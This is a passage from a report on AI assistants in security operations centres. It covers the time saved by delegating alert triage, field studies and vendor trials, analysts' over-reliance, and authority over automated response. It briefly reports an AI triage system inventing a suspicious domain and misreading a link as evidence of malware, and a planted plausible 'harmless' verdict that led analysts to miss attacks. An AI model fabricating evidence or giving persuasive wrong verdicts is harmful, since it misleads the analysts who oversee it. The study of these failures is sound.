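Most of these arrangements leave people with something to check, so Yaich and colleagues add supervising AI agents to their list as a thirtieth function. Delegation therefore replaces some work with supervision, and we can calculate when this saves time.

Suppose an analyst takes M minutes to handle an alert by hand and R minutes to review an AI draft. After review, the analyst rejects a share q of the drafts and handles those alerts by hand after all. Every alert then costs R minutes, and a share q of them cost another M, so the average is R + qM. Delegation saves time only if R + qM is less than M, which is the same as

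R < (1 − q)M.

If an analyst takes 20 minutes to handle an alert by hand (M), takes 6 minutes to review a draft from the AI system (R), and has to redo 20% of the alerts by hand (q = 0.2), the average time per alert is R + qM = 6 + 4 = 10 minutes, half the time of working by hand. With the other values unchanged, the saving would disappear if review took 16 minutes or if the analyst had to redo 70% of the alerts. An analyst who repeats every lookup to check it has an R close to M and saves almost nothing, however good the drafts are.

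Delegation saves time where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a draft names the owner of a device and links to the register, the analyst can confirm the name in seconds. It takes longer to establish that the AI system should also have searched another database, because the draft doesn't show what is missing.

The inequality treats all alerts as equally long, which overstates the time delegation saves, because analysts probably reject drafts most often on hard alerts. If the rejected fifth take 50 minutes each by hand, while the average over all alerts is still 20, delegation takes 6 + 0.2 × 50 = 16 minutes per alert and saves only 4. The inequality can also understate the saving, since an analyst who rejects a draft's verdict may still be able to use its lookups. It also leaves out set-up time. If the team spends 40 hours writing and testing instructions, and delegation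 saves 10 minutes per alert, it takes 240 alerts to recover that time, so delegation may never save time overall on a type of alert that comes up twice a month.

### The cost of errors that review misses

A wrong draft that the analyst accepts costs no extra time on the day, so it does not appear in R or q. To include it, let x be the added chance, per alert, of a wrong verdict that the team would have avoided by working by hand. Let L be the cost of such an error, converted into minutes of analysts' time. Delegation is then worthwhile only if

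R + qM + xL < M.

If the AI system corrects more mistakes than it introduces, x is negative, and delegation could be worthwhile even where it is slower. Whether people with AI are more accurate than people alone depends on the task, so a SOC cannot assume the sign of x.

Even a tiny increase in missed threats can outweigh the time saved by delegation. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million on average. If an analyst's time costs a dollar a minute, the 10 minutes saved per alert are worth $10. Assuming each extra miss leads to a breach of average cost, delegation saves money only if it causes fewer than one extra miss in 488,000 alerts.

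That standard is less strict than it sounds because real attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues also report that at one large SOC, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 488,000 alerts would include about 49 attacks, and the standard would allow the team to miss one that it would otherwise have caught. Many missed attacks do less damage than an average breach, or set off another alert later. If only one in ten missed attacks led to a breach of that size, the team could miss about one in five of the attacks. This limit depends so heavily on L that a SOC should estimate L for its own systems. People harmed by a missed attack, such as students whose records are stolen, may also put a higher figure on L than the team that saves the time.

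If 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, a short trial of 500 alerts has about a 5% chance of including even one. The trial could provide good estimates of R and q but almost no information about missed attacks. A SOC could learn more by planting simulated attacks in the queue and counting how many the analysts catch with and without the AI system's drafts.

Review time and missed errors also affect each other. If analysts under pressure cut their review from six minutes to one and still reject a fifth of the drafts, the SOC will record a saving of 15 minutes per alert instead of 10, but not how many more wrong drafts the analysts accepted.

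## How an AI assistant changes the handling of security alerts

Researchers have studied AI in working SOCs by taking shifts as analysts, reading the questions analysts typed into a chatbot, and comparing AI drafts with the reports analysts filed. The most detailed evidence comes from a security company and from the university with the tunnel alerts. Microsoft has run controlled trials of its own security products. One of these trials measured how often analysts catch an AI system's mistakes, which the field studies could not do.

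### An alert handled by hand

Security alerts are raised by detection rules in a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management), which collects records of activity from firewalls, laptops and servers. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports that a large company's SIEM may take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and produce hundreds or thousands of alerts per shift from a similar number of rules.

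Security operations centers typically sort analysts into tiers, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025). Junior analysts in Tier 1 triage incoming alerts and escalate anything complex or severe to Tier 2, which investigates in depth and repairs the damage. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and look for intruders that detection rules have missed.

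The university's SOC mostly does Tier 1 work. During the field study it had two managers, two full-time analysts and between 10 and 20 student analysts, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one or two years. By hand, a student would deal with a tunnel alert roughly like this:

1. Read the ticket, which gives an outside address, the time, and a domain name made of four common words joined by hyphens.
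2. Look up the outside address in several reputation services, which collect reports of malicious activity.
3. Search the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it around that time.
4. Check which device was using that internal address, since the network lends addresses to devices temporarily.
5. Find the device's owner in the registration portal.
6. Write a report, attach screenshots of the results, and close or escalate the ticket.

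Some analysts identify the device first and skip the reputation services if the traffic turns out to be routine, such as a software update. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether the alert was a real intrusion.

That judgement often depends on knowledge that isn't in any of these systems. *Bringing the Security Analyst into the Loop* (Rogers, 2019) describes how IBM researchers shadowed six analysts at two customers' SOCs in 2018. One analyst had received a flood of alerts that looked like a mass infection but came from staff in India sharing a story about a celebrity. The news site had the same address as a site that IBM's software classed as malicious. The analyst knew that the company had staff in India and that they were allowed to read the news.

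The analysts believed that no software could know their network as well as they did, and they often said "trust but verify." They also made little use of a diagram that IBM's AI product drew of each incident. Managers admired it, but analysts could not easily tell from it whether a suspicious connection had been blocked, which was one of the first things they wanted to know. The researchers spent only four days in the two SOCs, but IBM had little reason to invent the finding that its customers' analysts were ignoring its product.

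### What analysts asked a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and had volunteered to try the chatbot. They used it in a browser, separately from their other tools.

The largest group of queries, 31%, were about commands, the typed instructions that a computer has run. Analysts pasted in a command and asked what it did, which can be hard to work out when an intruder has disguised it. In another 22%, analysts asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, such as the description of an incident, and 11% were about code. About two in five exchanges consisted of a single query, and three-quarters of the rest had only two or three.

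Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did, all from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release about the research, states the same conclusion.

There are other possible reasons why analysts rarely asked GPT-4 for a verdict on an alert. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and the company forbade analysts to give it confidential data. There was little point in asking for a verdict when they would have had to leave out much of the evidence. GPT-4 also often pointed out suspicious behaviour when explaining a command, which is close to giving an unrequested verdict. Singh and colleagues read GPT-4's answers only for context and did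 not classify them, so their study is good evidence that analysts rarely asked for verdicts but much weaker evidence that GPT-4's verdicts did not influence them.

Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the chatbot only lightly. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, mainly because of 11 analysts. Thirteen analysts stopped within two months, most of them without signs of frustration. However, one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request. The study did not measure whether the chatbot made analysts faster or more accurate.

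### An AI system that does the lookups

In the university study, a language model was connected to the SOC's own records, which removed the main obstacle seen at eSentire. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida joined the SOC as Tier 1 analysts, trained on its tools and worked regular shifts. Over 14 months they kept notes on what slowed the work down and built an AI system that followed the routine they had learned. They used it on their own tickets first, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months.

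The system drafts reports in the SOC's usual format and includes the supporting evidence. The analyst can watch each lookup on screen, inspect the raw results afterwards, and ask for more or continue by hand. They then file a report in the ticketing system, using as much of the draft as they like.

The language model ran on a computer inside the SOC, so names and network addresses didn't have to leave the university. For most of the deployment, the model was GLM-4.7-Flash, which is fairly small and called tools reliably.

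Banstola and colleagues compared the system's draft with the analyst's final report on 108 tickets, from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets. Managers chose analysts with at least six months' experience because such analysts would be more likely to notice errors. Two researchers coded each ticket for what the analyst had kept, added or removed. They agreed on 99% of their coding decisions for the 78 tickets used to test agreement.

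### What analysts kept and what they changed

The analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). Banstola and colleagues conclude that the system's content reached the final report much more often than its judgement did.

Analysts seldom edited a draft heavily. The researchers scored the similarity between each draft and the final report, with 100% meaning that the same words appeared in both. The median was 96.7%, and 59 tickets scored at least 95%. A score near 50% usually meant the analyst had written a new report, since any two reports on the same alert share many names and addresses. On 20 tickets, the analyst pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only the recommendation.

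The overall rates hide a large difference between verdicts. The following table combines the study's counts:

| Verdict in the draft | Tickets | Closed as harmless | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

A draft with a verdict of harmless recommends no action, so the analyst has no recommendation to remove. All 34 recommendations that analysts removed came from the 70 drafts with other verdicts, which proposed action. On those 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation in 51% of cases and the verdict in 49%.

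The analysts' judgement therefore made a large difference. They closed 34 tickets with a less serious verdict than the draft's and only two with a more serious one. They never added an action to the system's recommendations or made a recommended action stronger. For two of the malicious tickets, they removed the recommendation because someone had already disabled the account or a firewall had already blocked the traffic.

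The 38 drafts that judged an alert harmless are harder to interpret. Analysts accepted all of these verdicts, which may mean that the verdicts were all correct, since most alerts are harmless, or that the analysts had stopped checking them. The difference matters because a wrong harmless verdict can end the investigation of a real attack. Banstola and colleagues had no independent check of accuracy. They acknowledge that the analysts could not provide one because the analysts had read the system's reasoning before reaching their own verdicts.

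### Uncertain verdicts and open conflicts

Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain drafts as harmless, including the 15 tunnel alerts. Banstola and colleagues attribute the system's uncertainty about the tunnels to the missing base rate rather than to faulty reasoning. In all 26 cases, the analyst deleted the system's statement of uncertainty from the report. A senior analyst who read only the filed report would not know that the evidence in the university's systems had been inconclusive.

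Supplying the missing knowledge can be hard because analysts may not think to write down the exceptions they know to a rule. On one ticket, an analyst told the system that everything ending in the university's own web address "is not malicious". This is a reasonable guide to most alerts, but a system that followed it would also clear a university computer that an intruder had taken over.

The system's draft verdict was the opposite of the analyst's on seven tickets, all of which the system labeled malicious and the analyst labeled harmless. The system was clearly wrong on one of them. A computer had contacted a public service that tells users their internet address. The alert included a link, as background for the rule that triggered it, to a page about malware that uses such services. The system named that malware and treated the link as evidence that the malware was on the computer, although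 its own search had found no matching activity there.

Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as matters of judgement. Five were about how much weight to give an address with no bad reputation when the traffic matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of these, the traffic came from a large cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, and the firewall had already dropped it. Anyone can rent a computer from such a provider, so a clean reputation is weak evidence of good intentions. But the analyst and the system may have been answering different questions, one about whether the traffic was malicious and the other about whether the ticket could be closed. The answer to both could be yes, since a blocked attack is still an attack but needs no further work.

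The records also include errors that didn't affect the verdict. On 12 tickets, the system failed to find a detail, such as the device's owner, and the analyst filled it in. On one tunnel ticket, the system named a suspicious domain that it had made up, following the four-word pattern of real tunnel names. The domain wasn't in the alert or any of the system's lookups, and the analyst discovered the error by asking where the domain had come from.

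The researchers take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. A single case is weak support for that claim, but it is fairly good evidence that the system seldom invented evidence, because the researchers had the raw results of every lookup. It would have been harder for them to notice a lookup that the system should have made but didn't.

### Why screenshots mattered

The system was available for more than four weeks before the researchers added screenshots on 28 May, but analysts used it on only three of the study's tickets in that time. It correctly described its lookup results in text, but analysts would not accept these descriptions, and one analyst repeated every lookup by hand.

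The analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers made the system do the same. Whenever it queried a service, a background browser opened the matching page and saved an image of it. The language model could write text but couldn't produce images, so an analyst could be confident that the result was real. This reduced the time an analyst needed to check a draft, which is part of the earlier calculation of when delegation saves time.

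Use then grew, although not immediately, and in the last four weeks of the deployment analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the system. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets after the change. The median similarity between draft and final report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the three tickets from before the change are far too few for a meaningful comparison, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Analysts may also have been getting used to the system. The better evidence is that the analysts had explained what they wanted, and the researchers working beside them noticed their attitude change once they got it.

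A screenshot shows what a reputation service displayed for an address, but not whether that was the right address to look up or whether the service's information was relevant. For example, the system was confused about the malware even though it had looked it up in a reputation service, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine.

### How analysts rewrote the instructions

Analysts mostly didn't correct the system in conversation, although Banstola and colleagues had expected them to. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no message after starting the investigation. Messages on the other 17 included requests for raw data, a question about whether the system had checked another tool, and a request for a joke. The kind of joint investigation that Tariq and colleagues propose would have been unusual in this SOC. Analysts discarded the draft's text on 24% of the tickets where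 they intervened and 7% of the others, probably because they intervened on the worst drafts.

Instead, they changed the standing instructions. Besides the order of the lookups, these set the point at which to abandon a line of inquiry and the layout of the report. Each analyst could save several versions and choose one for each ticket. Midway through the deployment, the researchers also added a revised default, which changed only the layout. The similarity between drafts and final reports varied with the instructions:

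| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

The similarity score can't establish the researchers' claim that analysts came to trust the system more as they shaped it, though the claim may be true. The score counts shared words, so instructions that make the system write like a particular analyst will raise it even if the investigation is no better. Tickets under the revised default scored much higher although the investigation followed the same routine, which suggests that this effect is large. Analysts also chose which instructions to use, and those who wrote their own may have been the keenest users to begin with.

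The instructions also make it harder to say whose work a draft was. If an analyst has told the system which records to search and when to stop, the system is carrying out that analyst's routine, so it isn't surprising that the analyst finds little to change. The analyst's agreement with the draft is therefore not an independent check on it. This fits Leonardi's account of imbrication quite well, because the analysts faced a constraint they could change and did so.

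### Whether it saved time

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the system saved its three main users 30–50% of their time. Their own measurements give less clear support. They recorded the time from loading a ticket into the system to closing it, and compared this with the analysts' estimates of how long tickets took by hand:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the system | Analyst's estimate by hand |
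|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20–30 if complex |

The recorded times include interruptions, so the working times with the system were probably shorter. But nobody timed the manual work. Use was voluntary, so analysts may also have picked tickets they expected the system to handle well. For A5, the system may have saved time, made no difference or added time, depending on how many of the 19 tickets were complex.

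People's impressions of time saved can be badly wrong. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked novices how much time Microsoft's security assistant had saved them on a set of tasks. The average answer was 38 minutes, but a control group without the assistant took only 5 minutes longer. Some of the control group gave up early, so the 5-minute difference understates the true saving, and experienced analysts may well be better judges. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on A2's remark that the system "probably saves me half the time".

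A2 also said the system left more time to examine tickets in depth because it took over the boring parts. If so, the minutes per ticket would understate the benefit. By the end, A2 would not work on tickets without it.

The researchers built the system they were evaluating, kept changing it during the study, and worked in a single university SOC. Analysts used the system unofficially, and the researchers expect they may be less cautious with one that management has approved. The study is strong evidence of what a few experienced volunteers did with the drafts, much weaker evidence about speed, and very little evidence about accuracy.

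### Microsoft's trials

Microsoft's trials had control groups, which the university study lacked, but Microsoft sells the products tested. Ndichu and colleagues grade its Copilot trial as vendor or preprint evidence, separately from peer-reviewed field trials. Microsoft's marketing sheet *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* presents the results as "gains you can get with Copilot".

In that trial, Edelman and colleagues gave 147 security professionals two simulated attacks and randomly chose which of them could use Copilot. Those with Copilot scored 7% higher on multiple-choice questions and finished about 23% faster, after an adjustment for accuracy. The largest gain was in written summaries, which contained an average of 6.95 out of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 in the control group. However, participants could paste in Copilot's summary. The language model that graded the summaries was also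 not instructed to check for unsupported claims, so an invented domain like the one in the tunnel ticket would not have lowered a summary's score.

Copilot helped professionals least when they had to choose a response to the attack. They were no more accurate than the control group on this task and took 26% longer, a delay that Edelman and colleagues attribute to Copilot's loading time. The university's analysts likewise found the system's evidence more useful than its recommendations. But the professionals in the trial worked without their usual tools, on tasks that Microsoft matched closely to what Copilot could do.

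Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared changes in live operations at organisations that had adopted Copilot with changes in a control group over the same period. Three months after adoption, the time to resolve an incident was about 30% lower relative to the control group. They caution that unmeasured differences could explain some of this reduction. For example, an organisation that buys a new assistant may be reorganising its SOC at the same time.

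*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the trial most relevant to the 38 harmless drafts. In it, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI agent was involved.

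Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain comes from not reading the emails the agent classifies as harmless. In the product, the agent closes these itself, and Bono calculated the gain as if it had done so in the trial. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the original set of 93 emails. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure falls to about 3.1 times.

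To see how analysts respond to mistakes, Bono planted two wrong AI verdicts in each queue. One was a malicious verdict on a harmless email, and the other was a harmless verdict on a malicious email, with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false harmless verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Of the analysts who saw the false malicious verdict, 54% got the email wrong, compared with 48% of those who didn't see it, a difference that may be due to chance.

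The trial's figures can support having analysts review the emails the agent marks harmless, though Bono concludes that they might as well not, since they tend to agree with the agent anyway. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts confirmed 88% of its correct malicious verdicts, so a team that read only the flagged emails would catch about 70% of the malicious ones. Reviewing the rest would catch 54% of the malicious emails the agent missed and raise the total to about 81%. Analysts working without AI caught 79%, though Bono found no statistically significant difference between that and the 70%.

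Reviewing the emails marked harmless therefore still catches attacks, but it takes a lot of time because most reported emails are harmless. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Each analyst saw only one false harmless verdict, so the 46% estimate is imprecise. Bono's explanations for the false verdicts did not obviously conflict with the emails, and real mistakes may be easier to spot.

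Over-reliance was also a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The university's analysts had some protection against this that Bono's did not, since they could inspect every lookup and knew the network. But they too read the AI system's verdict before giving their own, and nobody planted a false verdict among their 38 harmless drafts.

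## Trust, over-reliance and authority in security teams

A security team relies on an AI system when its members act on the system's output without repeating the work behind it. They must do this some of the time, because an analyst who repeats every lookup saves no work. Over-reliance means accepting output that the analyst should have checked or rejected. In Bono's phishing trial, for example, a verdict that wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless made analysts much more likely to miss it. The damage from such a mistake depends on who has the authority to act on the verdict and whether anyone can reverse the action in time.

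### What practitioners let a language model do

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in a security operations centre (SOC) and had used language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers, heads of security and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Each participant listed possible uses for language models and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow and argued against it.

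The researchers identified 15 uses in six groups: security engineering, detection, analysis, response, communication and knowledge. Participants rated writing tasks, such as incident reports and summaries of threat news, as useful and feasible. One engineer's SOC was testing automated report writing at the time of the interview and later put it into regular use.

A majority rejected language models for core decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Some objected that a model's output varies by chance. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. Others objected that a model lacks information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers made at night. The university's AI system had the same problem with students' network tunnels.

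Participants disagreed most about letting software act. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought it riskier to act late than to lock an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. These views are easier to reconcile if the risk depends more on which action is automated than on the technology. Locking an account by mistake is easy to reverse, but isolating a critical server by mistake can stop a business from operating.

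### What they had experienced and what they imagined

The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation. Experience and expectation differed most on safeguards. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, but only one had used it. Several suggested training a model further on security data, but no participant had done so. Participants also recommended running models on the organisation's own computers to protect confidential data, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their security operations centres.

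The labels make the findings look somewhat more solid than they are. The paper's reviewers pointed out that a use counts as "experienced" if even one participant had tried it. The researchers also recruited people with an interest in language models, mostly in western Europe.

Many participants wanted to adopt the models despite their doubts, because they believed competitors and attackers would adopt them anyway. A team can therefore come to rely on a system its members don't especially trust.

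### From false alarms to missed attacks

SOC staff have long complained about false alarms. As participants gave more work to language models, they worried more about attacks going unnoticed. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one head of security said. Participants rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks the researchers presented, ahead of invented output, bias, declining performance and data leaks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. The paper does not count attacks missed as a result, so it offers evidence that participants' worries changed but not that their error rate did.

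Most participants blamed over-reliance on people rather than on the models. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and persuasive explanations, and said that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. They also described a gradual change in habits. One manager's account went roughly like this:

1. People use a language model in private life and find that it works.
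2. They use it at work, check its output and find that it works there too.
3. They skip a check because it is easier.
4. They skip more checks, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it.

Experience does little to correct this habit because real attacks are so rare. At the rate Ndichu and colleagues reported, one real attack in 10,000 alerts, an analyst who closed 1,000 randomly chosen alerts without checking them would have only about a 10% chance of closing even one real attack. The analyst might never find out about it, in which case skipping the checks would seem to have worked every time.

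A majority of participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. Bono's trial gives this idea some support, because a false malicious verdict had little measurable effect on analysts' accuracy. But extra false alarms soon outnumber the attacks. Suppose one of 10,000 alerts is an attack, and the system catches it but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Analysts then receive about 200 false alarms along with the real one. If a more cautious system wrongly flags 5%, they receive about 500. An analyst who has found the flag wrong hundreds of times has good reason to stop reading carefully, so the team could spend its time on false alarms and still miss the attack.

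Many participants hoped that a model's reasoning and sources would help them catch its errors. Others had noticed that a model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer and that its citations are not always reliable. Bono's incorrect verdict of "harmless" also came with a plausible explanation. An explanation is most useful as a check when it leads the analyst to evidence that the model did not generate, such as the screenshots that convinced the university's analysts.

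The interviewers suggest an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Some analysts would see the model's reasoning, and others its sources or its stated confidence. This could separate several causes of over-reliance that the interviews can only list. It would probably not detect a habit that takes months to form, and Bono's trial, in which each analyst sorted 25 emails, could not detect one either. To measure the habit, a SOC would need to plant occasional wrong drafts over a long period, with a supervisor ready to correct any that got through, and see whether analysts caught fewer of them over time.

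### A companion built with the analysts

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team came to accept language-model tools that it had helped to design. Two doctoral students joined a multinational company's security operations center for six months in 2025, where they handled alerts as analysts and built the tools with the staff. A workshop paper, *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, reports the same fieldwork, with the same tools and many of the same quotations, so the two papers count as one study.

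The researchers first gained trust through an employee of the company, whom they call their internal advocate. The advocate introduced them to colleagues and discussed their plans with the teams. In the early weeks, the researchers could get approval just by mentioning the advocate's name or copying the advocate into an email. Later, staff contacted the researchers directly.

The tools had more difficulty. One, the query builder, turned an analyst's request into a search of the company's security logs. Its first version relied mostly on examples from the security vendor's website and could not read the alert under investigation, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts disliked it, and it disrupted their work. The researchers added a separate box for pasting in log data and asked analysts for examples from their own investigations. The analysts were willing but busy, and they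 provided examples only after the director of the security operations center told them to. Analysts then used the tool more. Their trust therefore depended partly on better output and partly on a manager making time for the work that improved it.

Another tool, for root cause analysis, drafted an account of how an incident had happened. Its instructions were to say when information was unavailable instead of guessing. A third looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the company's monitoring platform, and drafted emails to their owners. It could not do this without help, because the company's AI governance team had not authorised it to query internal systems. Analysts liked the tool, but further talks produced no new approval, so they kept supplying the data by hand.

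Hahn and colleagues found that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar requests produced similar answers, and whether the tool saved more work than it caused. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. One analyst said of a tool, "It helps with things I don't know". The researchers take such comments as a sign that analysts used the tools as companions and did not depend on them. But analysts are least able to notice mistakes in subjects they don't know, so even occasional use can involve over-reliance.

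The researchers measured adoption and opinion but did not run a controlled test of accuracy. They had also built the tools and befriended the users, who may have been reluctant to criticise them. An experiment by Kramer and colleagues, which Hahn and colleagues summarise, examined output quality more closely, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could become more readable and consistent, and took less effort. This supports keeping an analyst involved even in writing, the task practitioners were happiest to delegate. It is weaker evidence about live work, where the facts are still changing and the analyst may have many other tickets waiting.

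Hahn and colleagues also cite a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues of a tool meant to explain an AI system's output to security analysts. Analysts hardly used it, and it did not make them more accurate. Building such tools with analysts may lead them to use the tools more, but could still leave their accuracy unchanged.

### Who may act at three banks

A team can decide in advance which actions its software may take alone. Aktaruzzaman, Ahmad and Maynard (2026), in *A Structuration Approach to Theorizing Cybersecurity Practice*, examine such decisions using 20 interviews from an Australian, an Indonesian and a Malaysian bank. Their theory, STARC (Structuration Theory Adaptation for Resilient Cybersecurity), extends Giddens's structuration theory to security work. They argue that automated detection and response are also forms of agency, so an organisation needs rules about when software acts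 and when a person can overrule it. They therefore treat human and algorithmic agency separately.

An Australian bank had its own security operations centre, staffed around the clock. One morning at 09:00, an intruder began using part of the bank's cloud system to mine cryptocurrency. A detection rule fired at 09:02. Automated systems had isolated the affected environment by 09:05 and rebuilt it by 09:20, staying within limits the bank had set beforehand.

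The same bank treated taking a service offline differently. The SOC could recommend it, but the chief information security officer (CISO) or someone more senior made the decision. In one case the CISO decided on a 48-hour shutdown. Aktaruzzaman and colleagues present this as human authority over automated recommendations. Yet the SOC leader they quote was describing a recommendation from the SOC team itself, so the example shows who may order a disruptive action more clearly than who may stop the software. Nobody could realistically have held a meeting between 09:02 and 09:05, but people could control that response by writing its rules beforehand or undoing it afterwards.

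The Indonesian bank had rebuilt its security after a ransomware attack in 2018 or 2019. It aimed to detect an attack within 15 minutes and pass it to second-tier analysts within another 15. But one interviewee said that "the decision maker is not yet clear". The CISO made a recommendation, and the business unit that owned the affected application usually decided. The right analysts could therefore receive an alert within half an hour and then have to wait for someone to accept responsibility. If software isolated an important application in the meantime, the CISO and the application's owner might disagree about who was entitled to restore it.

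The Malaysian bank paid an outside company to do most of its triage. Inside the bank, a business continuity team gave advice, a committee decided on major actions, and the IT department carried them out. The CISO's team had no access to the firewalls, and the plan for handling cyber incidents was still a draft. Junior staff also found it hard to go over a manager's head. The committee had the final say, but if the outside company's analysts or software wrongly closed an alert as harmless, the bank might never find out, and the committee would then have no chance to overrule the decision.

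The comparison illustrates the theory but does not test it. The interviews came from earlier research on cybersecurity practice, and Aktaruzzaman and colleagues sorted the material using categories they already had in mind. The banks also differed in resources, outsourcing and regulation, so we cannot tell whether clearer authority made any of them safer. Nor do the interviews show how much of the automation used machine learning rather than fixed rules. In deciding who may overrule the automation, this distinction matters less than how quickly it acts and how easily someone can undo its actions.

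A proper test would compare many organisations, record who had authority over each automated action, and count the incidents that arose when that authority was unclear. A single SOC could learn something sooner from a drill in which software isolates a test server late on a Sunday night and the team times how long it takes someone with the authority to restore it to do so.

### How junior analysts learn the job

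Routine triage is an obvious task to automate, but many analysts start out doing it. A Level 1 analyst at the Australian bank described an 18-step manual process for phishing reports, which took 20 minutes per ticket. Level 1 analysts had one or two years' experience, and Level 3 analysts had five to ten. If software takes over the 18 steps, the bank will still need Level 3 analysts, who will have to learn the job some other way.

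Much of what routine triage teaches is what normal activity looks like. The university's analysts could recognise a student's tunnel because they had seen so many. Its student analysts stay for one or two years, so if software closed every tunnel alert from now on, after two years there would probably be no student analyst who had investigated one by hand. The knowledge would survive only in the few permanent staff and in whatever they had written down. No individual would have lost a skill, and a study that tested the same people before and after would miss the change. (Researchers have looked for individual loss of skill in medicine.)

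One participant in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without language models, and compared this to people losing the ability to read a paper map. Hahn and colleagues leave the long-term effect on skill and judgement for future research. Other participants disagreed about who should use the models. Some thought juniors benefited most, while others argued that only experts could reliably spot the errors. They could both be right, in which case juniors would gain the most from the models but also be the most easily misled by them.

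Security teams can also use language models to train staff. One head of security had introduced a training system at an office in India with high staff turnover. It generates exercises for different subjects and skill levels, and awards badges to analysts who pass. The head of security said that onboarding was much faster, although passing an exercise does not necessarily mean that an analyst can catch a real attack. At another organisation, juniors asked a searchable assistant their questions instead of going to senior colleagues, who then had more time for other work. However, senior colleagues who no longer hear these questions may not realise what juniors have misunderstood.

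In the companion study, a newly hired analyst began investigations with the root cause tool and thought it could help train others. A good draft can show a beginner how an experienced analyst would approach a case. But the beginner gets less practice deciding where to look first and may struggle to think of an explanation that the draft left out.

To learn, analysts also need to find out when they were wrong. The Australian bank's response team leader described formal reviews after incidents, but the Level 1 analyst had not seen one. The Malaysian bank did not hold them. Staff at the Indonesian bank turned lessons from past incidents into new detection settings. This improves the software, but analysts learn from it only if someone also explains what went wrong.

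### An AI system as the apprentice

*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn analysts' tacit knowledge, meaning what they know about the job but have not put into words. The agent would suggest steps in an investigation, and the analyst would accept them or explain what was wrong. A researcher working in the security operations center would take notes on these exchanges to identify the knowledge behind the corrections. Engineers would then use the records to improve the agent's instructions, give it better documents to consult, or train the model further.

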